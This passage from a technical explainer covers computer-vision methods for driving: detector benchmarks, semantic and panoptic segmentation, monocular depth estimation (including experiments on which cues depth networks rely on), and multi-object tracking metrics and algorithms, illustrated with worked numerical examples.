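Their claim that D-FINE does worse than RT-DETR on the new collections is also weaker than they suggest. It holds only at the lenient IoU threshold of 0.5, where D-FINE trails by 85.5 to 85.7. Over all thresholds, D-FINE leads by 60.6 to 59.6. That lead is much smaller than its 6-point lead on COCO, so the comparison still supports a milder version of the claim. A buyer who ranks detectors for a delivery robot by their COCO scores may well get the order right but badly misjudge how much the detectors differ.

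Much of the field is therefore still convolutional, but no longer all of it. DETR, RT-DETR and D-FINE have convolutional backbones but use attention in later layers, and most of YOLO26 is convolutional. Even a vision transformer begins by cutting the image into patches and applying the same weights to each, which is mathematically a convolution with a large stride. Jocher and colleagues, who work for the company behind many YOLO versions, call the YOLO family the most widely deployed in industry and attribute this to its standard convolutional operations, which run on almost any chip.

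The difference matters less to an inspector than it may seem. Attention removes the hard limit that receptive fields set in a purely convolutional network, but those fields could already cover most or all of the image. R-CNN's top convolutional layer had receptive fields of 195 × 195 pixels in a 227 × 227 image, and the last layers of the original YOLO drew on the entire image.

One-to-one matching has spread beyond DETR to models such as YOLO26, which has two heads on the same feature maps during training. The first learns from up to ten candidate boxes per object and needs NMS afterwards, while the second learns from a single box per object and does not. Training gradually shifts its emphasis from the first head to the second, which is the default in use and outputs at most 300 detections. Engineers who want the readable threshold back can still use the first head, which is usually slightly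 more accurate but takes some extra time.

YOLO26 also fixes a problem with how training assigns objects to grid points. Earlier versions assigned an object only to points inside its box, so an object narrower than the spacing of the finest grid, typically 8 pixels, could fall between the points and contribute nothing to training. At the focal length of Bertha's cameras, a person half a metre wide is 8 pixels wide at about 78 metres. YOLO26 enlarges such boxes when assigning grid points, but still trains the detector on their true size.

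Some chips do not support an operation that the default head needs, so the conversion software automatically switches to the head with NMS. Conversion can also affect accuracy. When Robinson and colleagues converted D-FINE to 16-bit numbers in the straightforward way, its score fell from 55.1 to 0.5, and a change to the conversion code restored it to 55.0. An investigator who has a detector's published weights therefore also needs the converted file that ran in the car.

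## Segmentation and depth: a class and a distance for every pixel

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, and depth estimation gives every pixel a distance. Engineers call both tasks dense prediction. Software that plans a car's path needs both as well as boxes, because the box around a pedestrian half hidden by a van also contains part of the van, and no box can usefully describe the road surface. For a frame the size of Bertha's and 19 classes, a segmentation network outputs about 8.6 million scores and a depth network about 450,000 distances.

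Similar layers can perform segmentation and depth estimation, but segmentation is much easier for people to check. They can lay a predicted mask over the photograph to see whether it covers the cyclist. But they can't tell from the photograph whether the cyclist is 20 metres away or 24, so checking a depth network requires a second instrument or a well-designed experiment.

### From one class per image to one per pixel

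The convolutional networks of the early 2010s classified whole photographs. Their last layers had a separate weight for every value in the feature map below, so they accepted only one image size and discarded positions. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, pointed out that such a layer is equivalent to a convolution whose filter covers the whole map. On a larger image, the same filter can slide across the map, and the network outputs a grid of class scores. The classifier AlexNet took 1.2 milliseconds for one image of 227 × 227 pixels, so 100 separate runs would have taken 120 milliseconds. Its converted version produced a 10 × 10 grid from a 500 × 500 image in only 22 milliseconds, because neighbouring windows share most of the computation.

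The best converted network had a total stride of 32, so it made one prediction per 32 × 32 pixel square, and enlarging this coarse grid to full size blurred the outlines. Long and colleagues added skip connections, which carry information from early layers, where positions are still exact, past the deep layers to the output. They computed extra class scores from layers with strides of 16 and 8 and added these to the enlarged deep scores. On PASCAL VOC, the mean IoU, which compares predicted and correct pixels class by class, rose from 59.4 to 62.4 with the stride-16 scores and to 62.7 with the stride-8 scores as well.

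The second gain is small partly because mean IoU hardly measures fine detail. Long and colleagues shrank the ground-truth labels by a factor of 32, enlarged them again and scored the result. The mean IoU was still 86.1, and it was 96.4 with a factor of 8. A segmenter could therefore miss many thin poles and distant pedestrians and still score well.

On the 2012 edition of VOC, the network scored 62.2, against 51.6 for the previous best system, and took about 175 milliseconds per image instead of 50 seconds. Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) raised the score to 67.2 in the journal version of *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*. In one of the failures that Long and colleagues published, the network labelled lifejackets in a boat as people.

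Training uses the same loss as classification, averaged over all $N$ pixels:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat p_i(c_i),$$

where $\hat p_i(c_i)$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class at pixel $i$. This average favours large regions. Suppose a pedestrian covers 1,600 of the 450,560 pixels in a frame. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 everywhere else but only 0.1 on the pedestrian has a loss of 0.018. A network that gives 0.95 everywhere, pedestrian included, has a loss of 0.051. The loss prefers the network that misses the person.

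Designers can correct for this by giving some pixels more weight. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015), in *U-Net*, did so for microscope images, in which cells of the same kind touch one another. They multiplied the loss at each pixel by

$$w = w_c + 10 \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{(d_1 + d_2)^2}{2 \cdot 5^2}\right),$$

where $w_c$ balances common and rare classes, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances in pixels to the two nearest cells. A background pixel in a narrow gap, two pixels from each cell, gets about 7.3 added to its weight. One that is ten pixels from each gets almost nothing. The network therefore learns to draw the thin line of background that keeps two cells apart.

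U-Net also introduced the field's most copied layout. An encoder repeatedly applies two 3×3 convolutions, then halves the width and height of the feature maps and doubles their number. A decoder reverses this step by step. At each size, skip connections copy the encoder's whole feature maps, not just class scores, to the decoder, which combines them with its own through further convolutions. Ronneberger and colleagues trained the network on very few images, 30 in one task, and created more examples by randomly bending them. In two cell-tracking tasks it reached an IoU of 92 and 78 per cent, compared with 83 and 46 for the next best entries.

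### Separating individuals: Mask R-CNN and panoptic quality

Weighting the gaps works for cells that lie side by side, but it cannot separate two pedestrians when one stands partly in front of the other, because there is no background between them. Instance segmentation gives each object its own mask but normally leaves out uncountable regions such as road and sky.

Mask R-CNN, the best-known method for instance segmentation, adds a third head to Faster R-CNN. He, Gkioxari and colleagues (2017), in *Mask R-CNN*, kept the heads for class and box, and had the new one output a small mask for each candidate region, typically 28 × 28 values, for every class. The loss is the plain sum

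$$L = L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{box}} + L_{\text{mask}},$$

and the mask term counts only the mask that belongs to the correct class. In use, the class head decides that the region contains a person, and the program then takes the "person" mask and marks every pixel above 0.5. The mask head has to decide only which pixels belong to the object. When He and colleagues made the classes compete at each pixel instead, as in semantic segmentation, mask AP on COCO fell from 30.3 to 24.8.

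Another improvement came from removing a rounding step. Faster R-CNN cut regions out of the feature map by rounding their edges to the map's grid. With a stride of 16, a box edge at pixel 215 corresponds to position 13.44 on the map. Rounding moves it to 13, or pixel 208, an error of 7 pixels. This error has little effect on classification but makes the mask's outline inaccurate. RoIAlign instead interpolates between neighbouring grid values, which raised mask AP from 26.9 to 30.3.

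The separate heads let an inspector see whether a bad result came from the wrong class, a misplaced box or a poor outline. They do not solve the case of the second pedestrian, however, because Mask R-CNN still applies non-maximum suppression to the boxes before it computes any masks. If this step deletes a person's box, that person gets no mask either.

Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018), in *Panoptic Segmentation*, combined the two tasks. Every pixel gets a class and, if the class is countable, the number of an individual object. Segments may not overlap, so each pixel has one owner. To score the result, Kirillov and colleagues match a predicted segment with a real one of the same class if their IoU exceeds 0.5. No real segment can have two such partners, because two segments that do not overlap cannot both cover more than half of it. Panoptic quality (PQ) is then

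$$\text{PQ} = \frac{\text{sum of the IoUs of matched pairs}}{TP + \tfrac12 FP + \tfrac12 FN},$$

where $TP$ counts matched pairs, $FP$ predicted segments without a partner and $FN$ real segments without one. Suppose a street contains four pedestrians. The network matches three of them with IoUs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, misses the fourth and invents one. PQ is 2.4 / (3 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.60. The same figure is the product of the average IoU of the matches (0.8), called segmentation quality, and a recognition quality of 3/4 = 0.75.

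Unlike pixel-based scores, panoptic quality (PQ) gives a distant pedestrian as much weight as a near one. Two leading systems in a 2017 scene-labelling contest had similar mean intersection over union (IoU), at 32.3 and 30.6, but their PQ was 27.4 and 19.3 because the second system had labelled small patches across its images as classes that were not present. In a car, each of those patches might be mistaken for an obstacle.

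Kirillov and colleagues also measured how well people agree, using 30 images that had each been labelled by different annotators. The images came from Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes and the standard benchmark for driving. Scoring one annotator against another gave a PQ of 69.6. A combination of the best networks of the time scored 61.2, but on different images, so the comparison is rough. The annotators agreed fairly well on outlines (84.1) and less well on which objects were there (82.0), and small objects caused most of the disagreement. The training labels for distant pedestrians therefore contain errors, and training treats those labels as correct.

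### Segmentation on request: SAM 3

All these networks have a fixed list of classes. A network trained on the 19 Cityscapes classes has no correct label for a mattress on the motorway. Promptable models instead let the user specify what to find. Meta's first two Segment Anything models outlined one object for each click or box. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every matching object in an image or a short video.

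The detector in SAM 3 follows DETR, but its attention layers first combine the image features with the encoded phrase. Each query then outputs a box, a mask and the probability that its object matches the phrase. A separate presence token estimates the probability that anything in the image matches, and the final score is the product of the two probabilities. If a query matches "cyclist" with a probability of 0.9 but the presence probability is 0.2, the final score is 0.18, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the model reports no cyclist. An engineer investigating a missed cyclist can see which probability was too low, but can't tell from these numbers why it was low.

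Much of the progress came from the training set. Carion and colleagues used models to propose phrases and masks. Other models, fine-tuned on human judgements, checked whether the masks were good and complete, and people corrected the difficult cases. This roughly doubled the speed of labelling and produced 52 million masks for 4 million different phrases. Phrases for things that are absent but easily confused with something in the picture were especially useful. Adding 30 of them per image raised the model's score for recognising whether something is present from 0.44 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect, but hardly changed the quality of the masks.

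On the team's own test of unrestricted phrases, SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the best earlier system and 72.8 for people. On LVIS, an older benchmark with a long list of classes, its mask AP was 48.5, and the previous best for a model not trained on that benchmark was 38.5. The Cityscapes result is less encouraging for driving. Prompted with class names, SAM 3 reached a mean IoU of 65.2, well above the 44.2 of a rival open-vocabulary model. But a specialised network that Kirillov and colleagues had used seven years earlier, trained on Cityscapes itself, reached 80.6 on the same validation set, so training on similar streets still helped more than a vocabulary of millions when the list of classes was short and known.

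SAM 3 needs about 30 milliseconds per image on an H200, a data-centre processor not found in ordinary cars, and in video it stays close to real time only for about five objects. SAM 3.1, which Meta released in March 2026, runs faster because it processes all the objects in a video together. For carmakers, the more immediate use is probably labelling recorded drives to train smaller networks. The large model's errors would then pass into the training sets of many others.

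### Learning distance from a single image

Bertha computed distances from two cameras with a formula. A single image does not contain enough information for such a formula, because a large, distant scene and a small, near one can produce the same picture. *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* (Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus, 2014) gives the example of a room and a doll's house. A network can still estimate distances well because real scenes have regularities, such as the typical sizes of cars and the fact that they stand on the road.

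Eigen and colleagues trained a network on measured distances. For street scenes these came from KITTI, a collection of recordings made by a car with cameras and a laser scanner. A coarse network views the whole image and predicts a blurred depth map. A fine network, whose outputs each depend on only 45 × 45 pixels, then sharpens it along the edges of objects. If $d_i$ is the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and the true distance at pixel $i$, the loss is

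$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2 \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{n^2}\Big(\sum_i d_i\Big)^2 ,\qquad \lambda = 0.5 .$$

The second term reduces the loss when errors go in the same direction. If every distance is 10 per cent too long, each $d_i$ is 0.095 and the loss is 0.0045. If half the distances are too long by that factor and half too short, the second term vanishes and the loss is 0.0091. Eigen and colleagues wanted the network to get the proportions of a scene right even when its overall scale was uncertain. They mention 3D modelling, where users rescale the result anyway. A car cannot rescale the distances afterwards, so for braking a uniform error of 10 per cent is as bad as a mixed one.

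### Training without measured distances

Laser scanners are expensive and measure only scattered points. Self-supervised methods avoid them by using a second view of the same scene as the training signal. Monodepth, which Godard, Mac Aodha and Brostow published in 2017, learned from stereo pairs. The network receives only the left image and predicts how far each pixel should shift to reach its match in the right one. The training program uses these shifts to build an artificial left image from the right image's pixels, then compares it with the real left image. If the network predicts a shift of 20 pixels at column 500, the program takes the colour from column 480 of the right image. With a focal length of 720 pixels and cameras 54 centimetres apart, that shift means a distance of 19.4 metres. A wrong distance usually produces the wrong colour, which raises the loss. After training, the network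 needs only one camera.

Its successor, Monodepth2, can learn from the video of a single moving camera. A second network estimates how the camera moved between frames, and the program uses that motion and the predicted depths to rebuild the current frame $I_t$ from a neighbouring frame $I_{t'}$. The error at each pixel is

$$pe = \frac{0.85}{2}\,\big(1 - \text{SSIM}\big) + 0.15\,\big|I_t - I_{t' \to t}\big|,$$

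where $I_{t' \to t}$ is the rebuilt frame and SSIM measures the similarity of small patches, with 1 for identical ones.

*Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2018), which introduced Monodepth2, makes two changes to deal with cases where this error is misleading. A piece of pavement visible now may have been behind a van in the previous frame, so even the correct distance gives the van's colour. Monodepth2 therefore uses the smaller of the errors from the previous and next frames. If the errors are 0.30 and 0.02, it uses 0.02, whereas earlier methods would have averaged them to 0.16.

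The other problem is a car ahead that travels at the same speed as the camera. It stays in the same place in the image, just as an infinitely distant object would, so the network would learn that it is infinitely far away. The remedy is a mask that keeps a pixel only if rebuilding the frame makes it match better than leaving the neighbouring frame as it is:

$$\mu = \Big[\min_{t'} pe(I_t, I_{t' \to t}) < \min_{t'} pe(I_t, I_{t'})\Big].$$

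The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. *Self-supervised Monocular Trained Depth Estimation using Self-attention and Discrete Disparity Volume* (2020) gives the complete loss, which applies this mask to the smallest error and adds a weighted term that favours smooth depth maps.

Video from one camera does not determine the overall scale, because doubling every distance and the camera's movement produces the same frames. Distances in metres therefore require some outside measurement. *MonoPP* (2024), a method for cars, gets the scale from the geometry of the flat road. Both losses reward any cue that makes the colours match.

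Recent networks train on much larger datasets. According to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), the newest single-image models learn from tens of millions of images and handle unfamiliar scenes far better than their predecessors. Other networks accept several views at once. VGGT, published in 2025 by researchers at Oxford and Meta, takes one to hundreds of images and outputs the camera positions and a depth map for each image in a single pass. Depth Anything 3, from November 2025, also accepts any number of views and predicts a distance and a viewing direction for every pixel. Where views overlap, such a network can use the shift between them, as Bertha's stereo matcher did, but learned layers now do the matching. Many driving systems then convert depth into a bird's-eye-view map.

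### Which cue does a depth network use?

A driver looking at a photograph of a car could judge its distance in two simple ways. One uses size. If the car is $H$ metres tall and $s$ pixels tall in the image, its distance is

$$Z = \frac{f \cdot H}{s}.$$

The other uses the point where the tyres touch the road. On flat ground, nearer points lie lower in the image. If the camera is $h$ metres above the road, the contact point is at row $y$, counted downwards, and the horizon is at row $y_h$, then

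$$Z = \frac{f \cdot h}{y - y_h}.$$

With $f$ = 720 pixels, $h$ = 1.65 metres and a contact point 60 pixels below the horizon, $Z$ is 1,188 / 60 = 19.8 metres. This method works for an object of any size, but it requires knowing where the horizon is. If the assumed horizon is 10 pixels too high, $Z$ becomes 1,188 / 70 = 17.0 metres, and if it is 10 pixels too low, 1,188 / 50 = 23.8 metres. A camera tilt of only about 0.8 degrees shifts the horizon by 10 pixels. For a car at 59.4 metres, whose tyres are 20 pixels below the horizon, the same error gives 39.6 or 118.8 metres.

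Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, found out how four published networks estimate depth. All four were trained on street scenes. Monodepth learned from stereo pairs, two others from video, and the fourth partly from measured distances. The researchers examined only the networks' inputs and outputs. They cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into free places in other KITTI images, at up to three times their original distance. In a control set, they changed both size and position, as real distance would. In a second set, they moved the car up towards the horizon but kept its size. In a third, they shrank the car but kept its tyres in the same place. They then read the predicted depth on a flat part of the car's front or rear.

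The two formulas give different answers for the altered cars. For a car 1.5 metres tall, originally at 19.8 metres, they predict the following:

| Pasted car | Tyres below horizon | Height in image | Distance by position | Distance by size | What the networks did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 px | 55 px | 19.8 m | 19.8 m | reference |
| Both changed | 20 px | 18 px | 59.4 m | 59.4 m | three followed closely, one overestimated |
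| Position only | 20 px | 55 px | 59.4 m | 19.8 m | roughly followed position |
| Size only | 60 px | 18 px | 19.8 m | 59.4 m | no change in distance |

When only the size changed, the distance estimates of all four networks stayed the same, so position was the main cue. Size still had some influence. When only the position changed, three networks overestimated the distance and one underestimated it, and Monodepth's estimates also scattered more.

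The networks' estimate for the shrunken car is defensible, since a toy car standing on the road at that spot really would be 19.8 metres away. The experiment showed that the networks depend on an object's position in the image, which allowed van Dijk and de Croon to predict where mistakes would occur. A network that relies on position must account for the camera's tilt.

Van Dijk and de Croon tested whether four depth networks correct for camera pitch by cutting strips from the images at different heights, which moves the horizon up or down as a tilt of two to three degrees would. All four corrected for the shift only partly. The preprint reports that when the horizon moved by 10 pixels, the road in Monodepth's depth map moved by only about 7. On unaltered KITTI images, where bumps and braking tilt the car slightly, the road moved by 6 pixels for every 10. The estimated distances of obstacles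 changed as well. If the full 3-pixel error affected the estimate for a car at 59.4 metres, that estimate would be off by 8 to 10 metres. When the images were tilted sideways, the networks also detected the roll but underestimated it.

When a car brakes, its nose dips, which moves the whole scene up in the image. A network that corrects too little for this will overestimate the distance to the obstacle ahead.

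To use an object's contact point, a network also has to find the object. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a refrigerator and a dog onto the road, and Monodepth's depth map showed flat, empty road in their place. Colour did not explain the failure, since turning all test images grey raised the average relative error only from 0.124 to 0.130. Replacing each object with a flat patch of its average colour, however, nearly doubled the error, to 0.244. Removing the middle of a car made little difference, but removing its bottom edge left only its sides visible in the depth map, as two thin objects.

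The experimenters suspected that the network relied on the dark shadow that appears under almost every car in KITTI. They varied the brightness and thickness of the bottom edge of a car shape over 60 backgrounds. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the estimated distance to within 10 per cent of the estimate for a realistic car. A white edge did not, even though it contrasted with the road about as strongly. When they painted a black shadow under the refrigerator and the dog, both appeared in the depth map, though the refrigerator appeared only up to the gap between its doors.

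This experiment is useful to an inspector because it gave a specific answer with little access to the network and without anyone interpreting its weights. Geometry gives a formula for each cue, so the experimenters could calculate in advance what a network using that cue would output, then build images in which the cues disagreed. The result is a rule in human terms, part of what Creel calls functional transparency. An engineer can use it to predict that the network will need retraining if it moves to a lorry with a higher camera. The engineer can also compare the depth map with the distance implied by the size of a detected box. A pedestrian's box does not shrink when the car's nose dips, so a growing difference between the two would reveal the error. Methods that find the pixels a depth network needs, such as the one in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth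 Estimation* (Hu et al., 2019), do not by themselves provide such a rule.

The test also has limits. Only Monodepth went through the experiments with shadows and unfamiliar objects, and all the images came from one collection with one camera mount. Van Dijk and de Croon did not establish why the networks preferred position. They suggest that the training set may have varied too little, or that the cause may be convolution, which treats a pattern alike in all positions but not at all sizes. Training practice makes the first explanation plausible. Eigen and colleagues, for example, rotated their indoor training images at random but left the KITTI images level because the camera was level. *GVDepth* (2024) defends the position cue for ground vehicles, since a fixed camera makes the depth of the road surface the same in every image, whereas the size cue depends on the focal length and on how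 large objects are in a given region.

### Whether newer networks behave the same way

The closest later work concerns networks that predict 3D boxes from one image. *Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021) altered the size and position of objects and found that these detectors' depth estimates were not robust to the changes. *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) used purpose-made images to test whether more recent depth networks respond to relative size.

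*DepthCues* (2024) examines whether large vision models develop the cues that people use, including size. This differs from van Dijk and de Croon's question, because a model may contain information about an object's size that has no effect on its depth map. *One Scene, Two Depths* (2026) probes how current single-image models handle geometric ambiguity, where more than one depth may be reasonable. *Self-Supervised Perceptually Interpretable Monocular Depth Estimation* (2026) instead builds a separation into the network. It splits the image into maps for colour, structure and brightness, estimates depth from each and merges the results, so that an engineer can see which map caused an error. However, these maps do not separate size from position.

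Repeating the pasted-car test on the networks of 2025 and 2026 would take little effort, and without it we can't safely assume either that they rely on position in the image as the older networks did or that they don't. Their training images come from many cameras at many heights and angles, which should make a fixed horizon a poor guide and favour other cues. But a carmaker who fine-tunes such a network on recordings from one vehicle restores the conditions under which the older networks learned to rely on position. For networks that use several views, the experimenter would need to paste the car consistently into every view, because otherwise the shift between views would imply a third, conflicting distance.

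## Tracking: keeping the identity of objects from frame to frame

A detector processes each frame separately, so it does not record that a cyclist in one frame is the same cyclist as in the previous one. Multi-object tracking adds this link by giving each object an identity number and collecting its boxes into a track. The planning software uses the track to predict where the object will go. If the tracker swaps the numbers of two pedestrians as they pass in opposite directions, their tracks wrongly show both turning round.

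### SORT: predict, match, update

The most common approach, tracking by detection, first runs a detector on each frame and then links the boxes in a separate step. Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, reduced the linking to a minimum. Their tracker, SORT, ignores the pixels and works only with boxes, which it gets from Faster R-CNN. For each frame it goes through four steps:

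1. **Predict.** A Kalman filter, the method Bertha used for obstacles, stores the position, area and shape of each track's box and the speeds at which the position and area change. It assumes that these speeds stay constant. A box centred on column 400 and moving 6 pixels per frame should next appear at column 406.
2. **Match.** SORT computes the IoU of every predicted box with every detected box, then pairs them so that the total IoU is as high as possible. It rejects any pair whose overlap is below a set minimum.
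3. **Update.** Each matched track corrects its estimate using the detected box. An unmatched track keeps its prediction.
4. **Start and end tracks.** An unmatched detection starts a new track with a speed of zero and a large uncertainty about that speed. The track has to collect further detections before it counts. SORT deletes a track after a set number of frames without a detection, which was one in the published tests.

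The matching step is harder than it looks. Suppose two tracks and two detections overlap as follows:

| IoU | Detection A | Detection B |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Track 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A greedy program takes the highest value first. It pairs track 1 with A, which leaves track 2 with B, for a total of 0.7. If the minimum overlap is 0.3, the program rejects the second pair, so track 2 gets no detection and B starts a new track under a new number. Pairing track 1 with B and track 2 with A gives a higher total, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best total without trying every combination, of which there are more than 3.6 million for ten tracks and ten detections.

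SORT considers only overlap, so the set of matches with the highest total overlap can still be wrong. But when a track jumps from one person to another, an engineer can find the reason in a small table of IoU values.

SORT had the highest accuracy among the compared trackers that use no future frames, and its tracking step ran at 260 frames a second on a single processor core. Much of the accuracy came from the detector. When Bewley and colleagues replaced an older pedestrian detector with Faster R-CNN, SORT's score rose from 15.1 to 34.0 on MOTA, a measure that deducts points for misses, false alarms and identity switches.

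They deliberately did not handle occlusion, arguing that it was rare and that handling it would complicate the program. As a result, a woman who walks behind a van gets a new number when she reappears, and the tracker no longer has an estimate of her speed. With the published setting, a track can end even if the detector misses the object in only one frame.

### DeepSORT: recognising a person by appearance

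Wojke, Bewley and Paulus (2017), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric*, added appearance to the matching. In their version, known as DeepSORT, a small convolutional network turns the image inside each box into a vector of 128 numbers. They trained it on over 1.1 million pictures of 1,261 pedestrians so that pictures of the same person give similar vectors. Each track $i$ keeps its last 100 vectors, and its distance from a new detection $j$ is

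$$d(i,j) = \min_k \left(1 - r_j \cdot r_k^{(i)}\right),$$

where $r_j$ is the vector of the detection and $r_k^{(i)}$ are the stored ones, all of length 1. With two numbers instead of 128, a stored vector (0.6, 0.8) and a new one (0.8, 0.6) have a product of 0.96 and a distance of 0.04. A new vector (1, 0) would have a distance of 0.4.

DeepSORT still uses position to rule out matches. A detection can join a track only if it lies within the region that should contain 95 per cent of correct detections, according to the Kalman filter. The published version of DeepSORT chose among the remaining pairs by appearance alone.

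DeepSORT keeps a lost track for up to 30 frames, but the predicted position becomes less certain the longer a person stays hidden. Suppose a detection lies 10 pixels from the predicted positions of two tracks. The first track was visible in the last frame, and its prediction has a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The second has been hidden for some time, and its prediction has a standard deviation of 20 pixels. The detection is 2 standard deviations from the first prediction but only 0.5 from the second, so the second track looks like the better match even though its prediction is less certain. DeepSORT therefore matches the most recently seen tracks first.

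On the MOT16 benchmark, with the same detections as SORT, identity switches fell from 1,423 to 781. False alarms rose from 8,698 to 12,852, mostly because the longer memory linked occasional false detections on fixed objects into steady tracks. In a car, such a track could do more harm than a single false box, since the planner may treat it as a standing person.

DeepSORT is also harder to inspect. An engineer can log that the tracker rejected a match because the appearance distance was 0.4, but can't tell from the 128 numbers describing each person's appearance why the network produced similar values for two people in dark coats.

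### CenterTrack: the detector predicts the motion

*Tracking Objects as Points* (Zhou, Koltun and Krähenbühl, 2020) moved the prediction step into the detector. Its network, CenterTrack, receives the current frame, the previous frame and a map with a blurred dot at the centre of each object found earlier. For every object it outputs a box and an offset, which is an estimate of how far the centre has moved. If a centre is now at column 420 and the network estimates that it moved 35 pixels to the right, the program looks for an earlier centre near column 385. The search radius depends on the size of the box and is 60 pixels for a box of 40 × 90 pixels. If the program finds no unmatched centre within that radius, it starts a new track.

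The matching is greedy and starts with the most confident detection. When Zhou and colleagues tried the Hungarian algorithm instead, the MOTA score stayed at 66.1, but a score for consistent identities fell from 64.2 to 61.0. Good offsets probably leave few conflicts for a more sophisticated algorithm to resolve.

The paper also compares the learned offset with other ways of predicting motion, using the same detector throughout. One alternative is optical flow, in which a separate network estimates the movement of every pixel. The first two columns show MOTA, and the last shows AMOTA, which averages a similar score over many confidence thresholds.

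| Motion model | MOT17, 25–30 frames a second | KITTI, 10 frames a second | nuScenes, 2 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 87.1 | 17.8 |
| Kalman filter | 66.1 | 87.9 | 18.3 |
| Optical flow | 66.1 | 88.4 | 26.6 |
| Learned offset | 66.1 | 88.7 | 28.3 |

At 25 frames a second, people hardly move between frames and any method works. At two frames a second, the Kalman filter barely improves on assuming no motion, while optical flow achieves most of the learned offset's gain without using information about tracks. The main advantage therefore seems to come from measuring motion in the images. Bertha's cameras delivered 25 frames a second, so the Kalman filter would be at much less of a disadvantage there.

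When CenterTrack is in use, the map of dots marking earlier objects contains the network's own mistakes. Zhou and colleagues trained it with the objects' true centres, but shifted some dots, deleted others and added false ones to imitate these mistakes. Without this noise in training, MOTA fell from 66.1 to 34.4. The network missed more than half of the people, partly because it had trouble finding anyone the dots did not already mark.

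CenterTrack links only neighbouring frames, so a person who disappears behind a van gets a new identity number when they reappear. A hand-written rule that kept lost tracks for 32 frames raised the identity score from 64.2 to 69.4.

### Track queries: identity inside the network

Each query in DETR looks up one object in a single image. *TrackFormer* (2021) introduced track queries, which carry an object's position and identity into the next frame. *MOTR* (Zeng, Dong et al., 2021) developed the same idea and removed the remaining matching rules. UniAD, a driving network trained as a whole, also uses track queries.

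In the first frame, MOTR has only ordinary queries, which it uses to look for new objects. If a query's score passes an entrance threshold, the list of numbers MOTR has computed for that query becomes a track query. In the next frame, MOTR uses this track query to look for the same object and the ordinary queries to look for new ones. All the queries exchange information through attention. MOTR needs no matching step because any box a track query outputs belongs to that query's track. It drops a track query when the query's score stays below an exit threshold for several frames.

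Training has to teach each query to stay with one person. When somebody first appears, the one-to-one matching from DETR assigns that person to an ordinary query, and the assignment then stays fixed. If the resulting track query drifts to a neighbour, the training program still compares its box with the original person's true box, and the loss rises. The loss covers a clip of up to five frames:

$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(L^{\text{track}}_t + L^{\text{new}}_t\right)}{\sum_{t=1}^{N} V_t},$$

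where $N$ is the number of frames and $V_t$ the number of objects in frame $t$. A wrong identity in the fifth frame can therefore change how the network encodes the person in the first. Lengthening the clips from two frames to five reduced identity switches from 257 to 155 in one test, and Zeng and colleagues saw fewer lost people and duplicate boxes where people hid one another. The network learns from examples how to combine appearance and motion, so no engineer has to choose a gate or decide which track goes first.

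The drawback is that nobody can read the rule MOTR uses to decide identity. If a track jumps from one woman to another, an investigator has no table of overlaps or appearance distances to check. The boxes, the scores and the two thresholds are still visible, but the decision to follow one woman rather than the other is as hard to interpret as DETR's handling of duplicates.

MOTR was also slow, processing about 7.5 frames a second on a data-centre processor, and its track queries tended to suppress the ordinary ones, which made it worse at finding new objects. *MOTRv2* (2022) addressed the second problem by adding a separate pretrained detector, whose boxes give the queries their starting points. This brought back some of the modular design that MOTR had removed.

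### HOTA, and which trackers lead

MOTA counts errors frame by frame:

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{misses} + \text{false alarms} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{true boxes}}.$$

Suppose a pedestrian is visible for ten frames. The tracker finds her every time but changes her number once. MOTA is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, whether the change happens in the middle or just before the end. Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, proposed a score, now widely used, that does register the difference. It combines detection accuracy (DetA) with association accuracy (AssA):

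$$\text{DetA} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN + FP}, \qquad \text{AssA} = \frac{1}{TP}\sum_{c} \frac{TPA(c)}{TPA(c) + FNA(c) + FPA(c)},$$

$$\text{HOTA} = \sqrt{\text{DetA} \cdot \text{AssA}}.$$

The first formula uses the numbers of correct boxes ($TP$), misses ($FN$) and false alarms ($FP$). The second is evaluated for each correct box $c$. $TPA$ is the number of correct boxes with the same person and the same track number as $c$. $FNA$ counts that person's boxes that the tracker missed or gave another number, and $FPA$ counts boxes with that number that belong to somebody else or to nobody. The final score averages HOTA over 19 IoU thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

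In the example, DetA is 1. If the number changes after the fifth frame, each box shares its number with half of the pedestrian's path, so AssA is 0.5 and HOTA is 0.71. If it changes after the ninth, nine boxes score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, so AssA is 0.82 and HOTA is 0.91.

HOTA gives detection and association equal weight, which may not suit use in a car. Luiten and colleagues point out that a driver-assistance system must above all detect every pedestrian. To predict motion over the next few seconds, it must also avoid mixing two people in one track, but keeping the same identity number for a person for a whole minute matters little. A buyer should therefore look at the separate parts of the score.

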